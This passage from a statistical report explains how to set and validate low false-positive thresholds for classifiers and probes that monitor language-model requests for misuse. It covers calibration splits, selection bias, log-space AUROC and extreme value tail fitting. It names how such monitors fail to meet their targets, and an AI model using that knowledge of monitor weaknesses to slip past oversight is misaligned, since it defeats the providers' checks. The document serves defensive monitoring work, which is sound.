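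Assumptions about the distribution can substitute for missing data. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer data set with only 31 cases of the type that doctors would least want to misclassify, fewer than the 59 that the umbrella algorithm requires. Their alternative assumes that the measurements in both classes follow multivariate normal distributions with the same covariance, and calculates the threshold from the fitted distributions. Gruffaz and colleagues object that this assumption is restrictive and that the covariance estimates can be unstable. They prefer to model only the tail of the scores, using extreme value theory.

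### Ties and saturated scores

Computers round detector scores, so the scores are not perfectly continuous, and a confident detector may give many requests a probability of exactly 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, every probability above about 99.8% rounds to 1.

Suppose that 40 of 100,000 benign requests have a score of 1, the maximum. The threshold, which is the fifth-highest score, is then also 1. No score can exceed it, so the detector flags nothing. The guarantee still holds, but the detector is useless. If the provider also flags scores equal to the threshold, the observed FPR jumps from 0 to 0.04%, and no threshold gives a rate in between.

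The best remedy is to save the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before the computer converts them to a rounded probability. Log-odds keep high scores apart. For example, 99.9% becomes 6.9 and 99.99% becomes 9.2. Ties can also be broken at random, but then the detector may flag one request and pass an identical one. Kramár and colleagues, discussing their two-stage system, note that deterministic policies are easier to implement and debug than random ones.

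A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts for such a classifier. Changing the prompt traded false positives against missed attacks, but no prompt reduced both compared with the original. A provider that needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% has to extract a finer score from the model, such as the probability it assigns to "yes".

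### Why calibration and evaluation need separate data

A threshold at the fifth highest of 100,000 scores produces exactly four flags in the calibration set, however good the detector is. Treating those four flags as a measured FPR of 0.004% would understate the expected rate of 0.005%. With the threshold at the highest score, the observed rate is always zero.

The guarantee still holds if the provider fixed the rank before looking at the scores. It fails if the provider then lowers the threshold to catch more harmful requests, or if the detector was trained on the calibration requests. Training lowers the scores of the benign examples it uses, so a threshold based on them will be too low for new requests. Tong and colleagues therefore split the benign data at random, train the detector on one half and set the threshold with the other. They also suggest repeating the split and combining the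 resulting detectors by vote. Their proof covers only a single split, although the voting version controlled the FPR in simulations.

A separate evaluation set can reveal problems that the calculation assumes are absent, such as duplicated requests or leaked training data, but it has to be large. Suppose the provider calibrates on 100,000 requests and evaluates on another 100,000. To confirm an FPR below 0.01% with 95% confidence, the evaluation set may contain at most four flags. This happens only if the fifth-highest score in the evaluation set is no higher than the fifth-highest in the calibration set, which by symmetry has a probability of one half. There would be ten or more flags 9% of the time. An evaluation set of a million requests would confirm the FPR bound about nine times in ten.

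### Picking the best of many detectors

Developers usually train many versions of a detector and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are benign and harmful examples reserved for such choices. The chosen version's apparent FPR is then too low, as it is when choosing among different detectors.

Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs for Gemini 100 times with different random seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of the FPR and the rate of missed attacks. The validation set had 8,283 benign prompts. Suppose that all 100 runs had a true FPR of 0.05%, or about four expected false flags each, and that their mistakes were independent. There would then be an 80% chance that at least one run had no false flags. A team that chose that run by false flags alone and reported its validation result would publish an FPR of zero, although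 the true rate was 0.05%.

The real bias is smaller because runs of the same design score the same prompts and make many of the same mistakes. Missed attacks also affect the choice. The loss gives the FPR ten times the weight of the miss rate, but there were only 483 validation attacks, so one missed attack adds about 1.7 times as much to the loss as one false flag. The validation set is also too small for a target of 0.01%, because a single false flag gives an FPR of 0.012%.

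Kramár and colleagues avoid the bias by choosing a run on validation prompts and reporting its results on separate test prompts. Luck on the first set should not carry over to the second. For one design, the chosen run had a test loss of 0.045, while the lowest test loss among the 100 runs was 0.022. Choosing on the test set would have cut the reported loss by about half without giving the team a way to find a detector that good in practice. The two sets also contain different kinds of prompt, so the team could not tune the threshold to the test distribution.

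Separate sets do not prevent bias when researchers use test results to choose a design. The team compared designs by test loss before selecting one probe for further experiments, which makes that probe's result slightly optimistic. An automated search can also favor designs that score well by chance. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. They attributed much of an early fall in validation error to "climbing randomness", and the final designs improved less on test data than on validation data. Evaluating each design with several random seeds reduced the problem.

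A provider without enough data for another split can make the threshold rule stricter. For example, it might set thresholds for 100 detectors on the same calibration set, knowing it may deploy any of them. Dividing δ by 100 keeps the total risk of exceeding the target at 5%, even when the detectors' mistakes are correlated. This raises the minimum sample from about 30,000 requests to about 76,000. With 100,000 requests, each threshold moves from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest.

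### Comparing detectors at low rates

Two detectors are hard to compare if their FPRs differ. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every threshold, and researchers often summarize performance by the area under this curve (AUROC). But FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, which has a maximum of 1, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still catch too little misuse at those FPRs to be useful for blocking.

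A more relevant measure is the detection rate at a fixed FPR, often 1% or 0.1%. Among 10,000 benign requests, the first corresponds to 100 flags and the second to only ten. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, considered a single FPR too noisy and introduced a log-space AUROC for comparing probes with other classifiers. It averages the detection rate over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If *d*(*f*) is the detection rate at an FPR of *f*, the measure, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1, is

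(1 / ln 100) ∫ *d*(*f*) d*f*/*f*, from *f* = 0.001 to *f* = 0.1.

Half of the result comes from FPRs between 1% and 10%, which are too high for most blocking systems. Suppose detector A catches 40% of attacks throughout the lower half of the range and 90% throughout the upper half, while detector B catches 58% and 70%. A scores 65% and B scores 64%, although B is clearly better at low rates. The lowest FPR in the range is still ten times the target of 0.01%.

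*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) used both measures for probes that monitor a reply as the model writes it. One of its test sets had about 11,000 benign conversations, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to about 110 flags. Some of its chemistry test sets were far smaller, and one had just 50 benign examples. A single flag in that set means an FPR of 2%, so the part of the range from 0.1% to 2%, about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale, depends on the one or two highest-scoring benign examples. The reported log-space AUROC for that set ranged from 47% to 62% across three language models with the same probe method, but a few benign examples could account for much of the variation.

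Errors in the threshold also make the reported detection rate uncertain. He and colleagues set the 1% threshold using the benign test examples, so the FPR on those examples is 1% by construction, and any error in the threshold affects the detection rate instead. The effect is larger when the detection rate changes steeply with the FPR. In the bell-curve example, a threshold at the highest of 9,999 benign scores has an expected FPR of 0.01%, and the detection rate at that FPR should be 90%. However, the middle 90% of such thresholds would catch between 72% and 94% of harmful requests. With a million benign scores and the threshold at the 100th highest, the range narrows to between 89% and 91%. Testing more harmful requests would not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty comes from the benign sample.

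Tong and colleagues include this uncertainty in their NP-ROC bands. For each threshold, they plot an upper confidence bound on the FPR against lower and upper bounds on the detection rate. One detector is convincingly better at a given FPR ceiling only if its lower bound on the detection rate is above the other's upper bound. In a test on gene data from 498 tumour samples, the bands of two of the three methods overlapped at every ceiling, so the test did not establish which of the two was better. For a ceiling of 0.01%, the bands need at least as many benign requests as the threshold rule does, which is about 30,000 at 95% confidence.

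## How does extreme value theory extend a score tail beyond the data?

Extreme value theory fits a standard curve to the highest observed scores and extends it to rarer scores. A provider can then estimate the threshold for an FPR of 0.01% from a sample with no more than two flags at that rate. The estimate depends heavily on how fast the fitted curve falls. In an example with 20,000 benign requests, three plausible curves that nearly agree over most of the data give thresholds 2.4, 3.7 and 6.0 units above the point where the fit begins.

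### The limit for maxima

By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent observations tend to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual observations are distributed. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima. Suppose a provider takes the highest score from each of many large batches of requests. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a fixed form as the batches grow, that form must belong to a single family, the generalised extreme value distributions.

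Formally, let *M*ₙ be the largest of *n* independent scores with the same distribution function *F*. Suppose there are numbers *a*ₙ > 0 and *b*ₙ for which (*M*ₙ − *b*ₙ)/*a*ₙ has a limiting distribution that is not concentrated on one point. Then, up to a shift and a change of scale, the limit is

*G*(*x*) = exp(−(1 + ξ*x*)^(−1/ξ)), for 1 + ξ*x* > 0.

The shape parameter is ξ (xi). When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−*x*)). This limit arises, for example, when scores are exponentially distributed. If each score exceeds *x* with probability e^(−*x*), the chance that the largest of *n* scores stays below *x* + ln *n* is (1 − e^(−*x*)/*n*)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−*x*)) as *n* grows.

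Most familiar distributions have a limit, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, give a well-known exception, a distribution whose values exceed *x* with probability 1/ln *x*. Its tail falls so slowly that no shifting or rescaling produces a limit.

### The limit for exceedances

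Batch maxima make poor use of the data because, as *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) notes, the method uses only some of the observations. If a provider splits 20,000 scores into 100 batches of 200, the 100 highest scores overall will fall in only about 63 of the batches. Keeping one maximum per batch therefore discards about 37 of those scores and keeps lower ones from the other batches instead.

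The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, leads to a method that uses every score above a high level *u*. The amount by which a score passes *u* is its exceedance. Under the same condition as for maxima, the exceedances approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) when *u* is high enough:

P(*S* − *u* > *y* | *S* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ), for *y* > 0.

The left side is the probability that a score *S* exceeds *u* by more than *y*, given that it exceeds *u*. The shape ξ is the same as for maxima, and the scale σ depends on *u*. When ξ is zero, the right side becomes e^(−*y*/σ). With a suitable choice of σ for each *u*, the largest gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as *u* approaches the upper end of the score distribution.

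The two theorems describe the same tail. When *n* is large and *t* is high, the chance that all *n* scores stay below *t* is *F*(*t*)ⁿ, or about exp(−*n*(1 − *F*(*t*))). Equating this with the limit for maxima gives

*n*(1 − *F*(*t*)) ≈ (1 + ξ(*t* − *b*ₙ)/*a*ₙ)^(−1/ξ).

Dividing this expression by its value at *u* cancels *n* and leaves the GPD formula, with σ = *a*ₙ + ξ(*u* − *b*ₙ).

### Three kinds of tail

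If ξ is negative, the tail ends at *u* + σ/|ξ|. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for example, has ξ = −1.

If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially. Raising the threshold by 2.3σ cuts the share of scores above it by a factor of ten, however high the threshold is. The exponential, normal and gamma distributions all have this limit, although the normal distribution approaches it very slowly.

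If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of the score and has no upper limit. Student's *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/6, so doubling a score far out in its tail divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2⁶, or 64. An exponential tail would eventually fall much faster.

### Peaks over threshold, step by step

Statisticians call the method "peaks over threshold". Their "threshold" is the level *u* where the fitted tail begins, which is much lower than the threshold *t* above which the detector flags a request. The method has four steps:

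1. Choose a high level *u*, such as the score that 1% of the calibration set exceeds.
2. Count the *N*ᵤ scores above *u* among the *n* benign scores, and subtract *u* from each to get the exceedances.
3. Fit a GPD to the exceedances, which gives estimates of σ and ξ.
4. Multiply the observed share above *u* by the fitted probability of going on to exceed *t*:

FPR(*t*) = (*N*ᵤ/*n*)(1 + ξ(*t* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

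Solving for *t* gives the threshold for a target rate α:

*t* = *u* + (σ/ξ)[(*N*ᵤ/(*n*α))^ξ − 1].

When ξ is zero, this becomes *t* = *u* + σ ln(*N*ᵤ/(*n*α)).

Suppose a provider has 20,000 independent benign scores. The top 1% are the 200 exceedances, and the fitted σ is 0.8. The table shows how far above *u* the threshold must lie for three values of ξ.

| Target FPR | Expected scores above, of 20,000 | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
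|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.48 | 1.84 | 2.34 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 2.41 | 3.68 | 6.05 |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | 3.00 | 5.53 | 11.92 |

The three curves nearly agree where data are plentiful, but at 0.01% the largest distance is two and a half times the smallest. With a shape of −0.2, the fitted tail ends 4 units above *u*, so the estimated FPR of any higher threshold is exactly zero.

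If the provider assumes that ξ is zero, it sets the threshold 3.68 above *u*. If ξ is really 0.2 and σ is still 0.8, the true FPR is 0.01 × (1 + 0.2 × 3.68/0.8)^(−5), or about 0.038%, nearly four times the target. Refitting σ with ξ fixed at zero would raise the fitted scale to 1.0, the mean exceedance, and lower the true FPR to about 0.022%. If ξ is really −0.2, the threshold is 1.3 units higher than necessary, so the detector detects less misuse and flags only about three benign requests in 100 million.

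### Estimating the scale and shape

The usual way to fit the GPD is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ that make the observed exceedances *y*₁, *y*₂, … most probable. A program maximizes

−*N*ᵤ ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξ*y*ᵢ/σ).

This method allows the shape parameter ξ to be positive, negative or zero. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the large-sample variance of the estimate of ξ as (1 + ξ)²/*N*ᵤ, where *N*ᵤ is the number of exceedances. With 200 exceedances and a shape near zero, the standard error is about 1/√200, or 0.07.

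An error of 0.07 in the shape ξ changes the threshold substantially. If σ stays at 0.8, the threshold for an FPR of 0.01% is 3.15 above *u* when ξ is −0.07 and 4.35 above *u* when ξ is 0.07. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 2.7 to 5.2. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because a sample that makes ξ too high tends to make σ too low, and the two errors partly cancel. Standard large-sample formulas that allow for this give the threshold a standard error of about 0.43. The FPR of a threshold set 3.68 above *u* would then be known only to within a factor of about 2.9, or between roughly 0.0035% and 0.029%.

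The fitted tail is only modestly more precise than counting flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 20,000 requests produce two flags on average, and the Clopper–Pearson interval after two flags runs from 0.001% to 0.036%. In terms of relative standard error, the fitted tail is about as precise as a direct count on 34,000 requests. If the provider knew that ξ was zero and had to estimate only σ, the fit would be as precise as a count on 90,000. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from knowing ξ, and 200 exceedances are too few to establish it. If ξ were actually 0.1, a standard test would fail to reject ξ = 0 about 70% of the time.

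Estimates become much less certain further beyond the data. For a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, the same formulas give an uncertainty of about a factor of 13 in each direction.

Small samples also bias the fit. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 20 to 50 exceedances and found that GPD fits tend to underestimate ξ and overestimate σ. The two biases partly offset each other, but fits extended too far still tend to underestimate the size of extreme events. A detector's threshold would then be too low, and it would produce more false flags than the provider expects.

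### The Hill estimator and its limits

An older method, the Hill estimator, averages the logarithms of the *k* highest scores after dividing each by the next score down, which serves as *u*:

*H* = (1/*k*) Σ ln(*S*ᵢ/*u*).

If the tail follows a power law with a shape of 0.2, the Hill estimator has a standard error of 0.014 with 200 exceedances, compared with 0.085 for maximum likelihood. But it requires positive scores and always gives a positive shape, so it cannot show that a tail is exponential or has an endpoint.

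The Hill estimator's result also changes if the provider adds a constant to every score, even though raising the threshold by the same constant would flag the same requests. Suppose the tail is exponential with σ = 0.8, and *u* is 2. The Hill estimate will average about 0.30, and the matching threshold formula, *u*(*N*ᵤ/(*n*α))^*H*, will put the threshold for an FPR of 0.01% about 6.1 above *u*. If the provider adds 10 to every score, the estimate falls to 0.06 and the threshold is only about 4.0 above the new *u*. The correct distance is 3.68 in both cases. Since the zero point of a detector's score is often arbitrary, maximum likelihood is safer.

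### Intervals for the threshold

A single best estimate of the threshold is too low about half the time, so a provider also needs a confidence interval. The simplest method, the delta method, adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which gives an interval from about 2.8 to 4.5 above *u* in the example. Belzile and Davison warn in their 2020 paper that such symmetric intervals can be "appallingly bad" for extremes, because a sample usually gives stronger evidence against a short tail than against a long one.

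A profile likelihood interval reflects this asymmetry. For each candidate threshold, a program finds the best-fitting values of σ and ξ that make the FPR at that threshold equal the target. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Belzile and Davison applied this method to 142 days of heavy rain at a Venezuelan airport to estimate the median of the largest daily rainfall in 50 years. The estimate was 148 mm, with an interval from 109 mm to 247 mm, which extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it.

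For the detector example, the average log-likelihood of 200 exponential exceedances gives an upper limit about 5.0 above *u*, compared with 4.5 from the delta method. A cautious provider could use this upper limit as its threshold. The best estimate of the FPR there is about 0.002%, a fifth of the target, so the detector would miss some harmful requests that the best-estimate threshold would catch. The highest of the 20,000 scores would lie about 4.7 above *u* on average, so the cautious threshold is no more lenient than using the highest score. If the GPD is correct, the cautious threshold gives greater confidence that the FPR is below 0.01%, since the highest score keeps it below that level only 86% of the time.

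A third method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and refits the tail each time, again drawing whole users or templates if requests come in groups. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, compare all three methods for setting cut-offs on calibration scores. They describe the profile likelihood as typically the most conservative, though its upper limit is sometimes hard to compute. They also warn that the bootstrap's upper limit may be too low.

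Pasche and colleagues also use an upper confidence limit as the cut-off, but they want the error rate to meet the target on average over possible calibration sets. They therefore divide the permitted error between the FPR at the estimated threshold and the chance that the confidence interval misses that threshold. For a target FPR of 0.01%, an even split would require a 99.995% confidence interval for the threshold that gives an FPR of 0.005%. The resulting cut-off would be far stricter than a provider would need for 95% confidence that its one threshold meets the target.

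### Where the tail should begin

The threshold *u* should be low enough to leave enough exceedances for the fit, but high enough to exclude ordinary scores, which provide little information about the extremes.

Two common plots help with the choice, and both use a property called threshold stability. If exceedances of *u* follow a GPD exactly, exceedances of any higher level *v* also follow a GPD, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(*v* − *u*). The mean exceedance above *v*, for ξ below 1, is then

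(σ + ξ(*v* − *u*))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in *v*. A mean-excess plot shows the average exceedance at each level. In the example, the line is flat at 0.8 if ξ is zero. If ξ is 0.2, it starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.25 per unit, and if ξ is −0.2, it starts at 0.67 and falls by 0.17 per unit. The analyst looks for the lowest level above which the plot is roughly straight.

A stability plot shows the estimated shape, with confidence intervals, at each level. The analyst looks for the lowest level above which the estimates are roughly constant. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) acknowledges that reading these plots requires subjective judgement. The plots can also look more stable than they should because the samples above neighbouring levels share most of their scores.

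In a 2026 paper, Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods for choosing *u* and found none entirely satisfactory. They applied many of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. The methods that fitted a GPD kept between 34 and 663 exceedances and estimated shapes from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the rainfall expected to be exceeded once a century ranged only from 108 mm to 125 mm. Methods based mostly on the Hill estimator gave estimates from 48 mm to 348 mm.

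The detector example shows a similar pattern. If the tail is exactly exponential, starting at the top 5% of the 20,000 scores leaves 1,000 exceedances and a standard error of about 0.03 for the shape, while starting at the top 0.2% leaves 40 and a standard error of 0.16. Yet the uncertainty in the FPR at the final threshold only rises from a factor of about 2.5 to about 2.9, because a lower *u* gives a more precise shape estimate but requires the provider to extrapolate further. This favors a fairly high *u* when the fit at lower levels is doubtful, as long as enough exceedances remain. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20.

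Often no level is exactly right, because the tail's shape changes gradually. Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to 10 million simulated exceedances from a normal distribution, whose limiting shape is zero. The fitted shape was −0.123 for the top 10% of the distribution and −0.088 for the top 1%. These fits still matched the true distribution well over the range that matters in practice.

For the benign bell curve used earlier in this report, the exact threshold for an FPR of 0.01% is 3.719. A GPD with a shape of −0.088 and the correct mean exceedance above the top 1% gives 3.722. Fixing the shape at its theoretical limit of zero, with the same mean exceedance, gives 3.89. At that threshold, the FPR would be about 0.005%, and detection would fall from 90% to 87%. A provider should therefore use a fitted shape even if it knows the theoretical limit.

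### Logits and probabilities

Many detectors report a probability between 0 and 1. Log-odds (logits) are generally better for tail fitting, as they are for avoiding ties, because probabilities compress the highest scores near 1. If *u* is a logit of 4, the exponential fit in the example puts the thresholds for false-positive rates of 0.01% and 0.001% at logits of 7.68 and 9.53, which correspond to probabilities of 0.99954 and 0.99993.

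The estimated shape also depends on whether the detector reports its scores as logits, odds or probabilities. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail with σ = 0.8, so their shape is zero. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are the exponential of the logit, so the share of requests with odds above *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−1/0.8). This is a heavy, power-law tail with a shape of 0.8. When *p* is close to 1, the difference 1 − *p* is almost exactly 1 divided by the odds, so the probabilities have a bounded tail that ends at 1, with a shape of −0.8.

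The usual large-sample theory for maximum likelihood also doesn't apply at a shape of −0.8, because it requires a shape above −0.5. If the logits have a positive shape, neither the odds nor the probabilities have a GPD limit. The odds then belong to the "super-heavy-tailed" class that Wadsworth and colleagues describe, which has a limit only after taking logarithms.

Changing the scale of the scores does not change the order of the requests, so with perfect knowledge of the tail, every scale would lead to the same decisions. With limited data, different scales can give different estimates. Wadsworth and colleagues analysed wave heights in the North Sea and then the squares of those heights, which are proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure. The estimated shape parameter was −0.12 for the heights, which implies a maximum possible wave height, and 0.11 for the squares, which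 implies no maximum. The estimated 100-year level was 14.7 m from the heights and 16.3 m from the squares after conversion back to metres.

The logit scale avoids the artificial ceiling at 1, but a GPD may fit some other transformation of the logits better. Wadsworth and colleagues estimate a power transformation together with the tail, so the final uncertainty includes uncertainty about the scale. A simpler check is to repeat the fit on a second reasonable scale and compare the thresholds. If they differ widely, the extrapolation depends on a choice of scale that the data do not determine.

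### Sampling error and the shape beyond the data

Confidence intervals for the threshold measure sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary if the provider drew another 20,000 requests from the same traffic. They depend on the assumption that the GPD, with the same σ and ξ, describes the tail from *u* to the threshold and beyond. More exceedances narrow the intervals whether or not that assumption is true.

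A provider can test part of the assumption. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), which concerns severity scores for language model output, recommends checking how well the GPD fits and whether the shape is stable across levels before drawing conclusions from it. These checks can reveal a poor fit among the observed scores, but they cannot test the curve beyond the data, where there is no information (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, 2026).

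Suppose the tail in the example is exponential with σ = 0.8 up to the score that 0.02% of benign requests exceed, and its scale triples beyond that score. This could happen if a rare kind of harmless request produced most of the very highest scores. Only about four of the 20,000 scores would lie in the changed part of the tail, too few to affect a fit to 200 exceedances much. A threshold set for an FPR of 0.001% by extending the original curve would have a true FPR of about 0.007%, seven times the target.

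Theory sometimes supports a particular tail shape, but convenience can also influence the choice. Gruffaz and colleagues assume that the tail is not heavy because a heavy tail might require a safety margin too large for the classifier to be useful. The need for a usable threshold explains why they make this assumption, but it is not evidence about the scores.

Extrapolating beyond the data can fail badly. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan state of Vargas, and the resulting landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison (2020) report that a model fitted to the annual rainfall maxima up to 1998 gave such an event a return period of about 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates.

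*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) treats a threshold from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as a fitted operating point that does not certify a false-alarm rate. To confirm the rate without an assumption about the tail, the provider still needs about 30,000 benign requests that it did not use for the fit.

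## Where has tail extrapolation been tested, and when does it fail?

No published study appears to have fitted a GPD to the benign scores of a language-model misuse detector and checked the prediction against a large held-out set. The evidence comes from other fields, including antibody testing, flood forecasting, network security and biometrics. In simulations, fitted tails usually gave better thresholds than normal curves did, but thresholds based on the best single estimate tended to be too lenient. Using an upper confidence limit mostly corrected this, with the drawback of stricter thresholds. The tests on real data are less informative because few could confirm a rate near 0.01% by counting.

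Recent papers on detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) set thresholds directly from the observed scores. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the 90th percentile of scores on about 100 harmless items. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses 450 harmless queries and targets false-positive rates between 1% and 10%, so the 1% threshold flags only four or five queries. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the false-positive rate that a threshold produces on realistic benign traffic, which a test of extrapolation would also require.

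### Simulations with a known answer

In *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024) compared ways of setting the cut-off for a new antibody test to reach a specificity of 99.5% (an FPR of 0.5%), using only 50 or 200 samples known to be negative. At that FPR, the expected number of false positives in 200 samples is one, the same as in 10,000 benign requests at an FPR of 0.01%. Similarly, 50 samples correspond to 2,500 requests.

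The team modelled two COVID-19 antibody tests as mixtures of standard distributions, so the correct cut-offs were known, and drew 10,000 data sets for each setting. They fitted the tail with a GPD, fixing the shape at zero and estimating only the scale. The table shows how far the average estimated cut-off was from the correct one, in the units of the test reading.

| Method | Test A, 50 samples | Test A, 200 samples | Test B, 50 samples | Test B, 200 samples |
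|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | −1.74 | −1.70 | −6.26 | −5.71 |
| Observed quantile | −0.93 | −0.37 | −3.60 | −1.77 |
| Tail fit to top 10% | −0.15 | −0.02 | −3.03 | −2.97 |
| Tail fit to top 5% | −0.50 | −0.02 | −2.73 | −1.35 |

Every average error is negative, so all the methods tended to set the cut-off too low and allow too many false positives. The tail fits did best on test A. On test B, quadrupling the sample barely improved the fit to the top 10%, which suggests that the top 10% did not follow an exponential distribution. Fitting only the top 5% halved the error with 200 samples, but with 50 samples it left only two or three values to fit, and the root mean squared error was 7.84, slightly worse than the 7.47 from the observed quantile.

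Pasche and colleagues simulated a problem closer to that of a misuse detector. They calibrated on 1,000, about 3,200 or 10,000 scores and aimed for error rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. They fitted a GPD to the top 5% of scores, estimating its shape as well as its scale, and evaluated the results on a separate set of a million observations. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

The best single estimate of the threshold allowed too many errors when the calibration set was small and the target was strict. One reason is that setting a threshold too low by some amount adds more errors than setting it too high by the same amount removes. In the earlier example with 20,000 benign requests, a fitted threshold that is too low as often as it is too high would have an average FPR about 16% above the target.

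The upper limit of a profile likelihood interval did much better. It met the target on average in almost every setting, but fell slightly short at one in 100,000 when the scores came from a neural network's predictions. It was often much stricter than necessary, especially for light tails. With 1,000 scores, and so only 50 exceedances, the calculation failed numerically in up to 85% of repetitions at the strictest target. It never failed with 10,000 scores.

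### Rivers and network traffic

Pasche and colleagues also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern. They calibrated on ten years of data and tested on the next 38, giving more weight to calibration days from the same season. The upper-limit method met its target at every confidence level and with every forecasting model.

This is encouraging, but the result at the strictest level, one day in 10,000, is weak evidence. Only 1.4 days in the test period should have exceeded the forecast limit, so a method met the target if at most one did. If days were independent, a method with twice the permitted error rate would still pass 23% of the time. A few floods also had a large effect on the results. At some of the lower confidence levels, coverage fell as the team added calibration years, probably because the largest floods came in years one, three and fifteen.

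Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to streaming data. Their algorithm fits a GPD to the top 2% of about 1,000 initial values and flags anything above the extrapolated threshold. It refits the tail whenever a new value falls between the 2% cutoff and that threshold.

In Siffer and colleagues' test on simulated Gaussian data with a target FPR of 0.1%, the estimated threshold moved closer to the correct value, 3.09, as more data arrived. They measured the error as a percentage of the threshold, which understates its effect on the FPR. A threshold 5% too low would raise the FPR from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

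In their test on real network traffic, the detector had a target false-positive rate of 0.01%. It caught 86% of malicious flows, with a false-positive rate of just under 4%. These two false-positive rates aren't directly comparable, because the target applied to 50-millisecond time windows, while the reported rate counted individual network flows, and the system flagged every flow in a suspicious window. The experiment therefore shows that the alarm was useful, but not whether the extrapolated threshold met its target.

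The updating rule never adds flagged values to the fit, so if some of them are benign, the fit leaves out the highest benign values and the threshold can drift down.

### A margin beyond the highest score

Gruffaz and colleagues set thresholds beyond the highest observed score. They wanted to avoid false negatives, but the same mathematics applies to false positives if benign requests replace the class they protect.

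In a detector's terms, their method first tests whether harmful scores reach significantly higher than benign ones. If they do not, it flags nothing. It then takes roughly the √*n* highest of the *n* benign scores and calculates their mean excess over the next score down, *b*. If a statistical test finds no sign that the tail has an endpoint, the threshold is

highest benign score − *b* ln(1 − *Q*),

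where *Q* controls the size of the margin. At *Q* = 0.95, the margin is three times *b*. If the test does find an endpoint, the threshold is the estimated endpoint.

With 1,000 benign requests, for example, a threshold at the highest score has an expected FPR of about 0.1%. If the tail were exponential and *b* equalled its true scale, the margin at *Q* = 0.95 would divide this by 20, giving 0.005%. In simulations with exponential or nearly exponential tails, the method met its target of 1/(*n* ln *n*) when *Q* was at least 0.9. Those simulations matched the formula's assumption about the tail, so they do not show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

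The main experiments used four real data sets with between about 25 and 500 examples of the protected class. The data sets covered card fraud, corruption among Brazilian public employees, cervical screening and another cancer screening trial, ScreenX. The experiments used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data in turn, and repeated it ten times. Each table cell gives the average number of protected cases missed per test fold, followed by the number of other cases correctly cleared. Both margin methods use *Q* = 0.95. The umbrella and risk-control methods, which choose a threshold from errors on validation data, use a logistic regression score.

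| Data set | Margin on one score | Margins on separate features | Umbrella | Risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.0 / 150 | 0.1 / 860 | 0.5 / 783 | 84.0 / 60,478 |
| Card fraud | 0.2 / 4,038 | 0.6 / 4,929 | 0.7 / 12,196 | 23.2 / 56,830 |
| Cervical screening | 0.1 / 2.7 | 0.3 / 8.5 | 0.4 / 12.4 | 2.5 / 64.1 |
| ScreenX | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 7.4 | 0.7 / 6.2 | 2.1 / 12.9 |

The margins reduced misses, but often greatly reduced the number of cases cleared too. A misuse detector has a single score, so the first column is the closest comparison. On the corruption data, the method in that column cleared only 150 of about 60,500 people who were not in the protected class. A misuse detector with the same performance would catch about 0.25% of harmful requests. Separate margins on several features clearly beat the umbrella method on corruption and ScreenX. On card fraud, the umbrella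 method missed about as many cases and cleared more than twice as many transactions. On cervical screening, a naive rule with no margin had the best ratio of cleared to missed cases.

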